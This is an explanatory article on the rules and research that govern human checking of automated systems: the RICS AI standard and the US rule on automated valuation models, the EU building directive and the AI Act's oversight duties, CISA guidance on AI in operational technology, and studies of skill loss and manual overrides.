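The RealPage settlement lets landlords refuse a recommended rent but doesn't require anyone to check it. Two recent sets of rules do require checks on automated valuations. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS), a London-based professional body with members worldwide, brought its AI standard into effect on 9 March 2026. A US rule on automated valuation models (AVMs) in mortgage lending took effect on 1 October 2025. Neither requires a firm to explain fully how its model reached a figure.

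### What surveyors must do

*Responsible use of artificial intelligence in surveying practice* (Pullinger and Rowlands, 2025) sets out the RICS standard. RICS standards use "must" for requirements and "should" for recommended practice, which a surveyor may depart from if another method works at least as well. The duties on using AI are all worded as "must", but the standard is less strict than this suggests because several of them are duties to write something down. For example, a firm must record how far it has tested a model in practice, and a firm that has done no testing could truthfully record that.

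The standard applies when an AI system's output has a "material impact" on a surveying service. A firm decides this by considering whether and how the output can influence the service. A summary of documents counts if the surveyor relies on it for a report, and so does advice on which part of a building to inspect for a fault. Software that books the surveyor's train tickets is presumably outside the standard.

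A firm has to record its decision on material impact, and its reasons, only when it decides there is one. There may therefore be no record of the doubtful cases, which an outsider would most want to review.

Surveyors who use AI must have a basic understanding of how the different types work and fail, and of the risks of errors, bias and data handling. For example, a surveyor should know that a model trained on few sales of a certain kind of property may value that kind badly, but she doesn't need to be able to read the model's code.

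### A thousand flats and a supplier who won't explain

Suppose a firm plans to value 1,000 flats for a landlord's annual accounts, using a model bought from a software company. The flats are worth £250,000 each on average. The model's figures will go into the accounts, so their impact is material.

Before buying the model, the firm must ask the supplier in writing about at least six matters:

- the system's environmental impact
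- who took part in developing it
- compliance with data and confidentiality laws
- permission to use data about individuals
- the accuracy, relevance and diversity of the training data, including known gaps
- the supplier's liability

The list covers the accuracy of the training data but not of the valuations. A sensible buyer of the tool would also ask how close its earlier estimates were to the sale prices of similar flats, and whether the supplier will give notice before changing the model.

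In this example, the supplier confirms that it complies with data law and caps its liability at the annual fee, but refuses to describe the training data or how the model works, calling them trade secrets. The firm may still buy the model, but it must work out what risks the missing information creates and enter them in its risk register. An entry of "Supplier declined to answer" would not be enough, because it doesn't name a risk. The staff responsible for AI decisions must review the register at least every quarter.

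The table shows what the firm might write.

| Record | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Material impact | The model's figures go directly into the client's accounts |
| Choice of tool | Considered valuing every flat by hand; chose the model for speed, with checks by surveyors |
| Register of AI systems | Model's name; used to value flats for accounts; first used 1 June; next review 1 December |
| Supplier's answers | Asked on 7 April and again on 21 April; no information on training data |
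| Practical testing | Compared the model's estimates with 60 recent sales that the firm collected itself |
| Risk register | The model may have learned from few flats above shops, and the client owns 30. Likelihood medium, impact high, rating amber. The firm accepts little risk here, so a surveyor will value all 30 |
| Reliability | A named surveyor accepts the model for ordinary flats but not for those above shops |

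The reliability decision is the most useful of these records. It must record the surveyor's assumptions, her concerns and the reasons for them, whether anything could reduce those concerns, and whether the output is fit for its purpose. A qualified, named surveyor must prepare or supervise it and accept responsibility for the output's use, which gives her a reason to examine the output closely and grounds for refusing it. If she decides the output is not fit for use, the firm must tell the client in writing and explain why.

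Before it uses the model, the firm must also tell the landlord in writing when and why it will do so. If the landlord asks, it must describe the system's basic workings and limitations. The firm can say that the model estimates values from past sales, but it cannot list limitations that the supplier has kept secret. The firm's comparison with the 60 sales may be the best information it has.

Pullinger and Rowlands accept that separate written reliability decisions are generally unnecessary for high-volume work. Writing 1,000 of them would remove much of the benefit of using the model. The firm is still accountable for every valuation and must have a person check a random selection of outputs, called a dip sample, at regular intervals. The standard does not specify a sample size.

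### What a dip sample can find

If a fraction p of the valuations is faulty and a surveyor checks n of them at random, the chance that the sample contains at least one fault is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 2 per cent of valuations are faulty, a surveyor who checks a sample of 50 has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.98^50) of finding at least one faulty valuation. She would need to check about 149 to raise that chance to 95 per cent.

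| Valuations checked | 1% faulty | 2% faulty | 5% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18% | 33% | 64% |
| 50 | 39% | 64% | 92% |
| 149 | 78% | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The formula assumes a very large batch. In a batch of 1,000 flats, 20 of them faulty, the surveyor needs slightly fewer checks because he or she never checks the same flat twice. Checking 138 flats is enough for a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one faulty one. At half an hour per check, 50 flats would take 25 hours and 138 would take 69, or nearly two working weeks.

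These figures also depend on the surveyor recognising every fault she sees. If she recognises only 70 per cent of them, the chance of finding one in a sample of 50 falls to about 51 per cent, and she would need 213 checks to reach 95 per cent. A surveyor who sees the model's figure before forming her own view may recognise even fewer faults, because of automation bias.

If a sample of 50 valuations contains one fault, the true fault rate could be well below or well above 2 per cent. A sample of that size contains exactly one fault about 31 per cent of the time when the true rate is 1 per cent, 37 per cent of the time when it is 2 per cent, and 20 per cent of the time when it is 5 per cent. The usual 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.05 to 10.7 per cent, which for the landlord could mean anywhere from one bad valuation to more than a hundred. Even if the sample contains no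 faults, the true rate could still be nearly 6 per cent.

A sample can also miss a bias that affects every flat. Suppose the firm counts a valuation as faulty only if it differs from the surveyor's by more than 15 per cent. The model values flats 4 per cent too high on average, and its errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Only about 14 of the 1,000 flats would count as faulty. Correcting those 14 would leave almost all of a £10 million overvaluation in the accounts.

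The same 50 checks could reveal this bias if the surveyor recorded the size and direction of each difference. The average of 50 differences has a standard error of 5/√50, or about 0.7 percentage points, so an average of 4 percentage points would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But this works only if the surveyor values the flats from her own evidence, without seeing the model's figures. If she relies on comparable sales that the model selected, she may repeat its mistake.

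A bias that affects only a small group is harder to find. About 21 per cent of random samples of 50 would include none of the 30 flats above shops, so the firm in the example values all 30 separately, in addition to the random sample.

### The American rule on valuation models

The American rule on automated valuation models (AVMs) covers mortgage originators, which make home loans, and secondary market issuers, which package loans into securities for investors. According to Mayer Brown's *Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Participants Take Note* (2025), the rule defines an AVM as any computerised model that these companies use to value a consumer's main home as security for a mortgage. Bunting and Brown write in *Final AVM Rule Affects Mortgage Originators and Secondary Market Issuers* that the loan can be for a business, so the rule can cover a café owner who borrows against her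 house.

Whether the rule applies also depends on the purpose of the valuation. A lender must follow the rule when it uses a model to decide whether to make or change a loan, or on what terms, but not when it only monitors the value of homes behind its existing loans. The landlord's 1,000 flats would fall outside the rule because nobody is using the valuations to make a loan. Zillow's costly home purchases would also fall outside it because Zillow was not lending against the homes.

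The six agencies that wrote the rule explain it in the Federal Register's *Quality Control Standards for Automated Valuation Models* (2024). Lenders and issuers must have policies and controls with five aims:

- ensure a high level of confidence in the estimates
- protect against manipulation of data
- seek to avoid conflicts of interest
- require random sample testing and reviews
- comply with laws against discrimination

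Congress set the first four aims in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the agencies added the one on discrimination. They left lenders to design controls to suit their own size, complexity and risks. Each lender therefore decides its own sample size, what counts as a fault and when it would stop using the model. The agencies argued that this flexibility would keep costs down and let the controls change with the technology. Most of those who commented on the proposal supported it.

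Some commenters wanted the rule to apply to the companies that develop the models, since lenders don't control how the models are built. The agencies replied that the law covers lenders and issuers, who should be able to get help from their suppliers. That may be realistic for a large bank, but a small lender has little bargaining power if the supplier refuses to show it anything. The agencies also thought independent organisations could usefully test models. This would help small lenders, because one competent test could serve hundreds of them.

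### Bank guidance after April 2026

When the agencies published the rule, they referred lenders to existing guidance for the details. Part of it, from 2011, covered model risk, the possibility of losses from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, three of the agencies replaced the 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the OCC, which regulates national banks, lists the withdrawn documents. The separate 2010 guidelines on appraisals, which contain advice on AVMs, are not among them.

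The new guidance is not binding, and the agencies say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. They expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to the FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), it generally does not apply to smaller banks unless they have significant exposure to model risk. Smaller banks must still follow the rule on AVMs, but they have less guidance on how to do so.

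The guidance excludes generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which can carry out tasks by itself. It covers other AI models, including the statistical models that value homes (AVMs). Banks would normally validate a model before first use, then compare its output with real outcomes, which for an AVM are later sale prices. The agencies acknowledge that a supplier may withhold its code, data and methods, but still expect a bank to understand the model's design and performance and to keep testing it.

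Under the guidance, banks should also consider whether several models share data or assumptions, because one error could then affect them all. For example, a lender that checks one AVM against another gains little if both were trained on the same sales data. Under the same guidance, the people who challenge a model should have enough expertise, independence and influence to get it changed. A valuer who can report a fault but cannot stop the lender from using the figure lacks that influence.

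On 4 November 2026, the OCC issued a framework for examining banks' use of generative and agentic AI. The National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* says the framework imposes no new requirements. It could matter to a bank that lets an AI agent order valuations and approve loans, because it covers human approval and ways to suspend the system or reverse its actions. Conventional AVMs remain under the April guidance.

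### The case for using a model nobody can fully explain

A firm can test whether a model is accurate without knowing how it works. If the model's estimates have stayed within 5 per cent of sale prices for thousands of similar flats, that is good evidence that its estimate for the next one will be close too. A clear explanation of an untested model is much weaker evidence. Requiring full explanations might also exclude accurate models in favour of simpler, less accurate ones. Human valuers cannot always fully explain their own judgments either.

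Pullinger and Rowlands acknowledge that AI outputs may not be fully predictable or explainable, and instead require a decision about whether the outputs are reliable. The American agencies similarly rely on testing and controls. This is reasonable for ordinary homes with plenty of recent sales.

Testing a model against past sales works less well where sales are rare or the market has changed. Past accuracy is little guide to how well the model will value the first flats in a new type of building, and a lender may have to wait years for enough sales to test it. An explanation of the valuation could show earlier that the model leaves out something important, such as a short lease. A firm that has neither an explanation nor relevant sales should send the property to a valuer.

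Other laws can require some explanation. When the agencies were preparing the AVM rule, the CFPB, the American consumer finance regulator, warned lenders that they could not use a model they did not understand if it left them unable to give applicants the legally required reasons for a refusal. A lender might still be able to say that the home's value was too low without explaining how the AVM had reached it.

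### When records replace checking

A firm could keep most of the RICS records and still know very little about its model. It could send the supplier six questions, get no useful answers, record an amber risk and note that it had done no practical testing. It could then check five of the 1,000 flats. If 2 per cent were faulty, it would have less than a 10 per cent chance of finding one. A named surveyor would still have to accept the figures, but she might do so because the file looked complete.

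The records have some value because RICS takes its standards into account in disciplinary cases, and Pullinger and Rowlands expect courts to do the same. A surveyor who accepted an untested model would have difficulty defending that decision. But by then the client would have relied on the valuations. RICS could make the checks more useful by requiring firms to justify their sample size, say what counts as a fault and decide in advance how many faults would make them stop using the model.

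Paul Beeston, a partner at the consultancy Rider Levett Bucknall, told a panel reported by RICS that he worried about automation bias and thought the standard's emphasis on professional scepticism would help. He also said that staff are often eager to use AI tools before their firms have followed the procedures needed to adopt them. RICS offers case studies and a sample risk document that may help firms comply, but these do not show that firms are complying.

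American regulators appear to be asking banks harder questions about AI. In June 2026, CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* reported, citing unnamed sources, that examiners were asking banks about AI in lending, human oversight, suppliers and controls for shutting systems off. The article covers AI in general and does not report how many lenders test their automated valuation models properly. An examiner could judge this by asking each lender how many valuations it sampled last year, how many were faulty and what it did about the faulty ones.

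Neither the RICS standard nor the American rule requires a firm to keep a minimum number of valuers in case its model fails. If 20 surveyors each completed ten desk valuations a day, they would need five working days to replace the model's figures for the landlord's 1,000 flats.

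## Rules for AI that controls buildings

European law requires the owners of many buildings to install automatic controls, but it doesn't require them to employ anybody who understands those controls. The requirement comes from the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1275* (2024) on the energy performance of buildings. Member states must make larger non-residential buildings install "building automation and control systems", the directive's name for a BMS, wherever this is technically and economically feasible. The deadlines depend on the rated output of the heating, air-conditioning and ventilation equipment. REHVA, a federation of European heating and ventilation associations, gives these dates:

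| Buildings | Rated output | Automation and control | Automatic lighting controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-residential | Over 290 kW | 31 December 2024 | 31 December 2027 |
| Non-residential | Over 70 kW | 31 December 2029 | 31 December 2029 |
| New homes | Any | 29 May 2026 | – |

The 290-kilowatt threshold comes from the previous directive, whose article *Inspection of air-conditioning systems* set a 2025 deadline for buildings with air conditioning of that size. The 70-kilowatt threshold will affect much smaller buildings. If an office needs 100 watts of cooling per square metre, 290 kilowatts serves about 2,900 square metres and 70 kilowatts only 700. The owner of an office that small is unlikely to employ an engineer.

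The system in a non-residential building must be able to:

- monitor, log and analyse energy use continuously, and allow people to adjust it
- compare the building's efficiency with a benchmark, detect equipment that is losing efficiency, and inform the person responsible for the building
- communicate with other equipment in the building, including equipment from other manufacturers
- monitor indoor environmental quality, since 29 May 2026

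These functions can help with over-dependence. Engineers can use continuous logs to investigate faults, and equipment that works with other manufacturers' products makes it easier to replace a supplier. But all four are requirements on the equipment. A building would still comply if its system reported a loss of efficiency every week to a manager who had never learned what the report means. iTeh Standards' *Checklist of compliance of building automation with EPBD requirements* describes a guideline whose listed readers are policymakers, planners, owners and inspectors, but not the people who operate the system.

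### Which building systems are high-risk

The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes duties about people, but most apply only to "high-risk" systems. The Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules people have written, so the Act does not cover the duct-pressure rule or most conventional BMSs, however poorly their operators understand them.

Under the EU AI Act, an AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how people use it. Article 6(1) covers AI that is a safety component of a product listed in Annex I, or is itself such a product, if the law on that product requires an independent assessment. Article 6(2) covers the uses listed in Annex III. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* mentions critical infrastructure among these uses. AI used in critical infrastructure is high-risk under Article 6(2) only if it is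 a safety component.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, redefined a safety component as one intended to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or one whose failure endangers them. AI used solely for convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety does not count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

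The table applies these tests to five systems, all of which use AI.

| System | Probably high-risk? | Duties start | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort control in an ordinary office | No | – | Whether a failure could hurt anyone |
| Fire-alarm controller in a cloud data centre | Yes | 2 December 2027 | Whether the site counts as critical infrastructure |
| Cooling controller in the same data centre | Unclear | 2 December 2027, if at all | Whether cooling counts as a safety function |
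| Safety component of a lift | Yes | 2 August 2028 | How far the Commission will relax the design duties |
| Safety component of an escalator | Yes, but machinery law will set the duties | 2 August 2028 | The content of the new machinery rules |

#### The office

A controller that only keeps an office comfortable and saves energy is not a safety component. A wireless thermostat whose radio needs an independent assessment is not high-risk for that reason alone, because the Omnibus excludes products assessed only for radio interference and similar risks.

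If the same controller runs the fans that clear carbon monoxide from an underground car park, its failure could kill somebody, so it would count as a safety component. But it would be high-risk only if it also belonged to a listed product or had a listed use, and an ordinary office is not critical infrastructure. A dangerous building system can therefore fall outside the high-risk rules.

#### The data centre

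The Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that explain its purpose, give fire-alarm controllers in cloud computing centres as an example of a safety component of critical infrastructure. A learned controller that decides from smoke and heat readings whether to sound the alarm would probably be high-risk. The Act takes its definition of "critical digital infrastructure" from another EU directive, which lists cloud and data-centre providers. That list probably doesn't cover a company with a few servers in its basement.

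A supplier can claim an exemption for a system in an Annex III area that poses no significant risk of harm. The supplier must document its reasons before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see them. It would be hard to justify an exemption for software that decides whether to warn people about a fire.

It is less clear whether cooling systems count as safety components, although they are the closest case to the DeepMind controllers. Heat damaged storage hardware in Sydney, so a cooling failure can endanger property. But the same recital describes safety components as systems that protect infrastructure without being necessary for it to work, and a data centre cannot work without cooling. A recital guides interpretation but does not have the force of an article, so a court could decide either way.

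A supplier might argue that its controller only saves energy, while conventional controls protect the servers. The argument would be stronger for a plant that automatically returns to its written rules, as the two plants in Luo and colleagues' trial did. It would be weak for a controller that drives the valves directly with no fallback mode.

#### The lift

Lifts are among the products listed in Annex I of the EU AI Act, and the law on lifts requires an independent assessment. If a machine-learning system checks that the doorway is clear before the doors close, its failure could injure a passenger, so it is probably high-risk. Software that only decides which lift to send is meant to save time, so it would normally not be high-risk.

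The law on lifts has its own list of safety components, but that list does not determine what counts as a "safety component" under the AI Act. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines treat the term as a separate concept that only the AI Act defines.

Escalators come under machinery law, which the Omnibus largely separated from the AI Act. The Commission must add equivalent safety requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. These will include human oversight as part of the design, but Article 26 of the Act, which sets duties for the organisation using the AI, does not apply to machinery. For lifts, the Commission can relax the Act's design duties where existing lift law gives equal protection, but it cannot use this power to relax Article 26. A building owner may therefore have different duties for a lift and an escalator in the same lobby.

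#### What remains unsettled

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) include practical examples, but the draft came out in May, before the new definition of a safety component became law. According to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, the consultation ran until 23 July and the Commission planned to finish the guidelines by the end of 2026. The final version will not be binding. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the firm expects national authorities to follow the guidelines.

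### What operators must be able to do

The supplier of a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it. The European Commission's online copy of the amended *Article 14* lists five things that the overseers must be able to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The data centre's fire-alarm controller illustrates all five.

Overseers must understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected behaviour. For example, they should know if its training data included very few battery fires. They don't have to predict every output.

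Overseers must remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. If a controller has correctly attributed 400 alarms to dust, an operator may accept the same explanation for the 401st without checking, even if she knows about automation bias.

This duty is hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess human oversight. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) note that responsibility is divided unevenly between suppliers and users, and that a duty to be aware of something is difficult to enforce. An inspector could test behaviour instead, by mixing wrong outputs with correct ones in an exercise and counting how many of the wrong ones the operators reject.

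The supplier has to make clear what the controller's output means. If the controller displays "0.8" beside a server hall to indicate an 80 per cent chance of fire, an operator who reads the number as a severity score might wait instead of acting.

An operator must be able to disregard or reverse the controller's output. For example, the operator must be able to evacuate the hall even if the controller has found no fire. Reversing a decision is harder, because nobody can undo the release of fire-suppressing gas. The operator would need a delay before the release and a button to hold the gas back.

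**Stopping the system.** Overseers must be able to intervene or halt the system "in a safe state". Switching off all fire detection would not be safe, so the ordinary detectors must be able to sound the alarm without the AI. Halting a cooling controller is also unsafe if the cooling plant stops with it, because the servers will overheat.

Of the three tests for over-dependence, Article 14 covers detection best. On prediction, it requires only a general understanding of what the system can do and where it fails. It is weakest on takeover, because operators could meet every requirement and still be unable to do the system's work for a day. Article 15 mentions backup plans, but only as one way for a supplier to make a system robust.

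### What the organisation must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority", as well as support. Authority matters because skilled staff may not be free to act, as Zillow's pricing experts found.

The organisation must also follow the supplier's instructions and monitor the system. If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a serious risk, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities. A data centre can safely suspend its fire-alarm controller only if something else can detect a fire, so the duty to suspend use is a practical reason to keep a fallback mode working.

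If the organisation controls the data going into the system, it must make sure that the data is relevant and representative. In a building, this duty might well cover the condition of the sensors.

The owner must keep the logs it controls for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. That is short for a building, because an engineer investigating a heating fault in December would want to see how the plant ran the previous winter. An owner should therefore keep logs for at least a full year.

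Article 26 lets organisations arrange their own staff and resources. Like the RICS standard for surveyors, it doesn't set a minimum number of people who must be able to take over.

An organisation can also acquire the supplier's duties by changing what a system is for. If the owner of a cloud data centre bought an AI system for comfort control and used it to direct smoke out of the building during a fire, the owner would probably become the legal provider of a high-risk system. The original supplier would normally have to share technical documents and known weaknesses, unless it had clearly stated beforehand that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system.

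Article 4, on AI literacy, also applies to ordinary offices because it covers every organisation that uses AI. Before the Omnibus weakened it, organisations had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support its development. A short course for the facility manager might be enough, even if she still could not tell when the controller was wrong.

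### Later dates and older systems

Most high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Many building systems may remain exempt for years after that. The Act will not apply to a high-risk system already on the market when the duties start, unless its design later changes significantly. The Omnibus extends this exemption to later units of the same type and model. A supplier that sells its first fire-alarm controller in November 2027 could still sell identical ones in 2032 without Article 14 or Article 26 applying to them. Suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

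The exemption is hard to apply to a controller that keeps learning. The second version of the hotel controller trains a new model every night. After a year, its documented design might be the same even though its behaviour has changed a great deal. The Omnibus does not specify whether retraining can count as a significant change of design.

### Guidance from CISA and its partners

Voluntary guidance from security agencies deals more directly with fallback and loss of skill. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, published on 3 December 2025, is the joint work of agencies from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Operational technology means computers that monitor or control physical equipment, and the agencies' definition includes building management, fire control and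 physical access systems.

The guidance is meant for critical infrastructure, but a hotel or office owner could use much of it. It focuses on AI that learns from data, but it says organisations may also apply the advice to conventional automation, so it could help with a rule-based BMS that the AI Act does not cover.

#### Human decisions

CISA and its partners advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decisions, because a problem can grow before operators notice it. They also say that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

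For AI that changes how equipment runs, the agencies suggest bringing in a person when a reading crosses a safety threshold or conflicts with a separate sensor's. This is more practical than having a person approve every action, which nobody could keep doing for a controller as fast as Google's. If the software only gives advice, staff can put its recommendations through the site's usual process for approving changes.

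Operators also need to know how often the AI's warnings are wrong. Suppose a model examines 10,000 readings, of which 100 show a real fault. It catches 95 of those and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the 9,900 healthy readings, or 495. Only 95 of its 590 warnings, about 16 per cent, are correct. An operator who had heard the model was "95 per cent accurate" might shut down a healthy chiller.

#### Loss of skill

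The agencies warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may overlook safety information that the AI misses. They recommend training people to check its output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, or their own senses.

The agencies also recommend writing clear procedures and asking for explanations of the AI's decisions. But they consider it an open question whether current explanation methods are good enough for operational technology. Independent measurements are probably the safer investment for most buildings. The agencies do not specify how much manual practice is enough.

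#### Fallback

Owners should set thresholds at which a plant stops using AI and returns to conventional automation or manual control. Their emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. These measures go further than Article 14's safe halt because they require some way to keep the plant running.

For large cooling plants, conventional automation is usually the better choice, because staff may run out of time to do the work by hand, as they did in Sydney.

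#### What to demand from suppliers

The agencies tell owners to demand details of a product's AI features and where its models run. They also recommend a software bill of materials, a list of the software's components. Suppliers should tell owners if they find that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action.

Owners should ask whether the product can work without a constant internet connection, and should be able to switch off its AI features. This protects them from being locked out if the supplier's cloud service fails or the supplier goes out of business, which is a different kind of lockout from the one in the KNX attacks.

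The agencies state that these recommendations create no legal duties. An owner can still make them binding on a supplier by putting them in the purchase contract. For example, a contract for a chiller controller that uses machine learning could require an on-site switch that returns the plant to its written rules. It could also let the owner withhold the final payment until an engineer has tested the switch with the internet cable unplugged.

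## Keeping staff able to check and take over

A contract can give an owner a switch that turns off a learned controller, but staff on shift must recognise when to use it and know what to do next. The best experiments on how people keep or lose these skills come from aviation and medicine. The evidence from buildings is mostly about overrides, and much of it comes from engineers' anecdotes and companies with a commercial interest.

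### What airline pilots forgot

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. The researchers removed different automated aids and counted the pilots' errors.

The pilots could still steer, although only two of them ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot which way to steer) turned off. When they flew the arrival with both off, they missed 15 per cent of their assigned speeds, compared with 8 per cent under full automation, but the difference was not statistically significant.

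The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one of the 16 finished without a significant error. Seven misplaced the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three descended below the permitted minimum. Nearly all could still work the old radio equipment. Their mistakes came from failing to consult the chart, work out where they were and decide what to do next.

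Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong with the altimeter, but 12 still strayed from their assigned altitude. Those 12 were all five pilots who never compared it with another altimeter and seven of the 11 who did. Pilots who had practised handling puzzling instrument readings in training did no better. The researchers suggest that the training may cover only a few familiar failures.

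If the same pattern holds in buildings, a technician might remember for years how to start a chiller but lose the ability to decide which one to start first. In Sydney, that decision mattered more than knowing how to start one. Drills should therefore include faults that the staff have not seen before.

The study cannot measure how much skill these pilots lost, because nobody tested them before they began using automation. They also got less help than a real copilot would give, because theirs had instructions not to offer any. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors, but that does not prove that inattention had eroded their skills.

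Casner and colleagues also describe a 1971 experiment in which Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots and then kept them from flying for four months. The pilots' handling of the controls remained good, but their memory for procedures and their ability to recognise abnormal situations declined significantly. Pilots may not fly on instruments alone if they have gone more than six months without practice. Practice also mattered in a larger test of 57 airline pilots, *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014). These intervals are only a rough guide for a chiller plant, where events usually happen more slowly and staff may have started with less training.

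### Whether doctors lost skill after using AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 (*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, 2025). The tool switched on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it.

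The researchers compared unassisted examinations in the three months before and the three months after the tool arrived. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 patients before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4 per cent). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

Regular days without automation may not be enough to keep staff sharp. In a study by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors still did 47 per cent of their examinations without AI, and their detection rate fell anyway. The researchers suspect that people who get used to support become less focused without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less while the AI was on.

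But the AI may not have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and the doctors may have been more hurried. The number per examination of advanced adenomas, which matter most, barely changed.

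Later results are more reassuring. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. They counted the colonoscopies that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
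|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after removal differed significantly from its rate before. However, the confidence interval for the experienced doctors includes a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial does not rule out a moderate loss. Three of the inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

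The two studies may both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using AI in their other examinations and the Norwegian doctors had stopped. The loss could be a lapse of attention that ends when doctors stop using the tool. A Japanese hospital is more comparable to the Polish case because it had AI in only half of its examination rooms. Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no decline in unassisted detection there over three years. Pedersen and colleagues caution that ordinary learning over that long a period could hide a loss.

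A review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, found direct evidence of skill loss in only one study, the Polish one. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now". The evidence is too weak to justify building owners refusing useful automation, but the risk is plausible enough to justify cheap precautions such as independent thermometers, which keep working when staff stop paying attention.

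### What is known about building operators

Studies of building operators have mostly asked them about their work rather than tested their skills. In *Managing Commercial HVAC Systems*, Balaji, Weibel and Agarwal (2016) interviewed ten operators at five American institutions and found that their building management systems did not address several of the operators' main concerns. *Communication Breakdown*, by Ruiz, Day and colleagues, draws on 72 interviews in seven countries, some with people who ran hospitals, but it is about how operators get on with occupants.

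*Behavioral strategies to bridge the gap between potential and actual savings*, a Californian study by Moezzi, Hammer and colleagues (2014), comes closest to addressing operators' skill. It combined interviews, a workshop and four case studies. The obstacles to saving energy that it lists include minimal staffing, confusion over what skills the job requires, building management systems that are hard to use, and poor training on those systems. Most operators did not regularly see their building's energy bills, so they had little chance to learn what their decisions cost.

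None of these studies compared operators before and after automation, or timed them running a plant by hand. A large hospital group could do this fairly cheaply by giving every engineer the same simulated faults, installing learned controllers at half of its sites, and repeating the test with new faults a year later.

### Overrides that help and overrides that linger

An override is most useful when staff have information that the software lacks. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) models a community centre where older people stay until 22:00 but the heating schedule lets the building start cooling at 20:00. On a cold day, a staff override removed two hours of discomfort and used 77 extra kilowatt-hours, about 1 per cent of the building's energy use that day. The simulated case favours the override, but a real caretaker could easily face the same problem.

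The same override becomes wasteful if nobody cancels it. Suppose it stays on for 30 equally cold evenings and the group meets on only four of them. The override wastes about 2,000 kilowatt-hours over the other 26 evenings.

Engineers often find equipment left in manual override. Cx Associates (2014), an engineering firm, describes a chiller plant where an operator had dealt with a problem by switching a motor's speed control from "Auto" to "Hand", which made the motor run at a constant speed, possibly for months. In an ideal pump, power rises with the cube of speed, so a pump that needs only 70 per cent of full speed uses about 34 per cent of full power. Leaving it at full speed nearly triples its energy use. Cx Associates suggests an alarm for any equipment left in "Hand".

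At another site, a power cut reset all the controls and cleared the forgotten overrides. According to utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency*, chiller load then fell by 6 per cent and the buildings' energy use by 8 to 25 per cent, after adjusting for weather. The company had helped optimise the system, so it has an interest in the result. The restart may also have cleared other faults.

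Overrides often begin with a complaint. Buildings' *Are Your HVAC Controls Helping or Hurting?* (2015) describes a manager who changes the permitted temperatures because a room is too hot, then forgets to change them back. FSE (2026) notes that staff often enter an override on a busy day with no process for confirming when it should end. A time limit on overrides would deal with most such cases.

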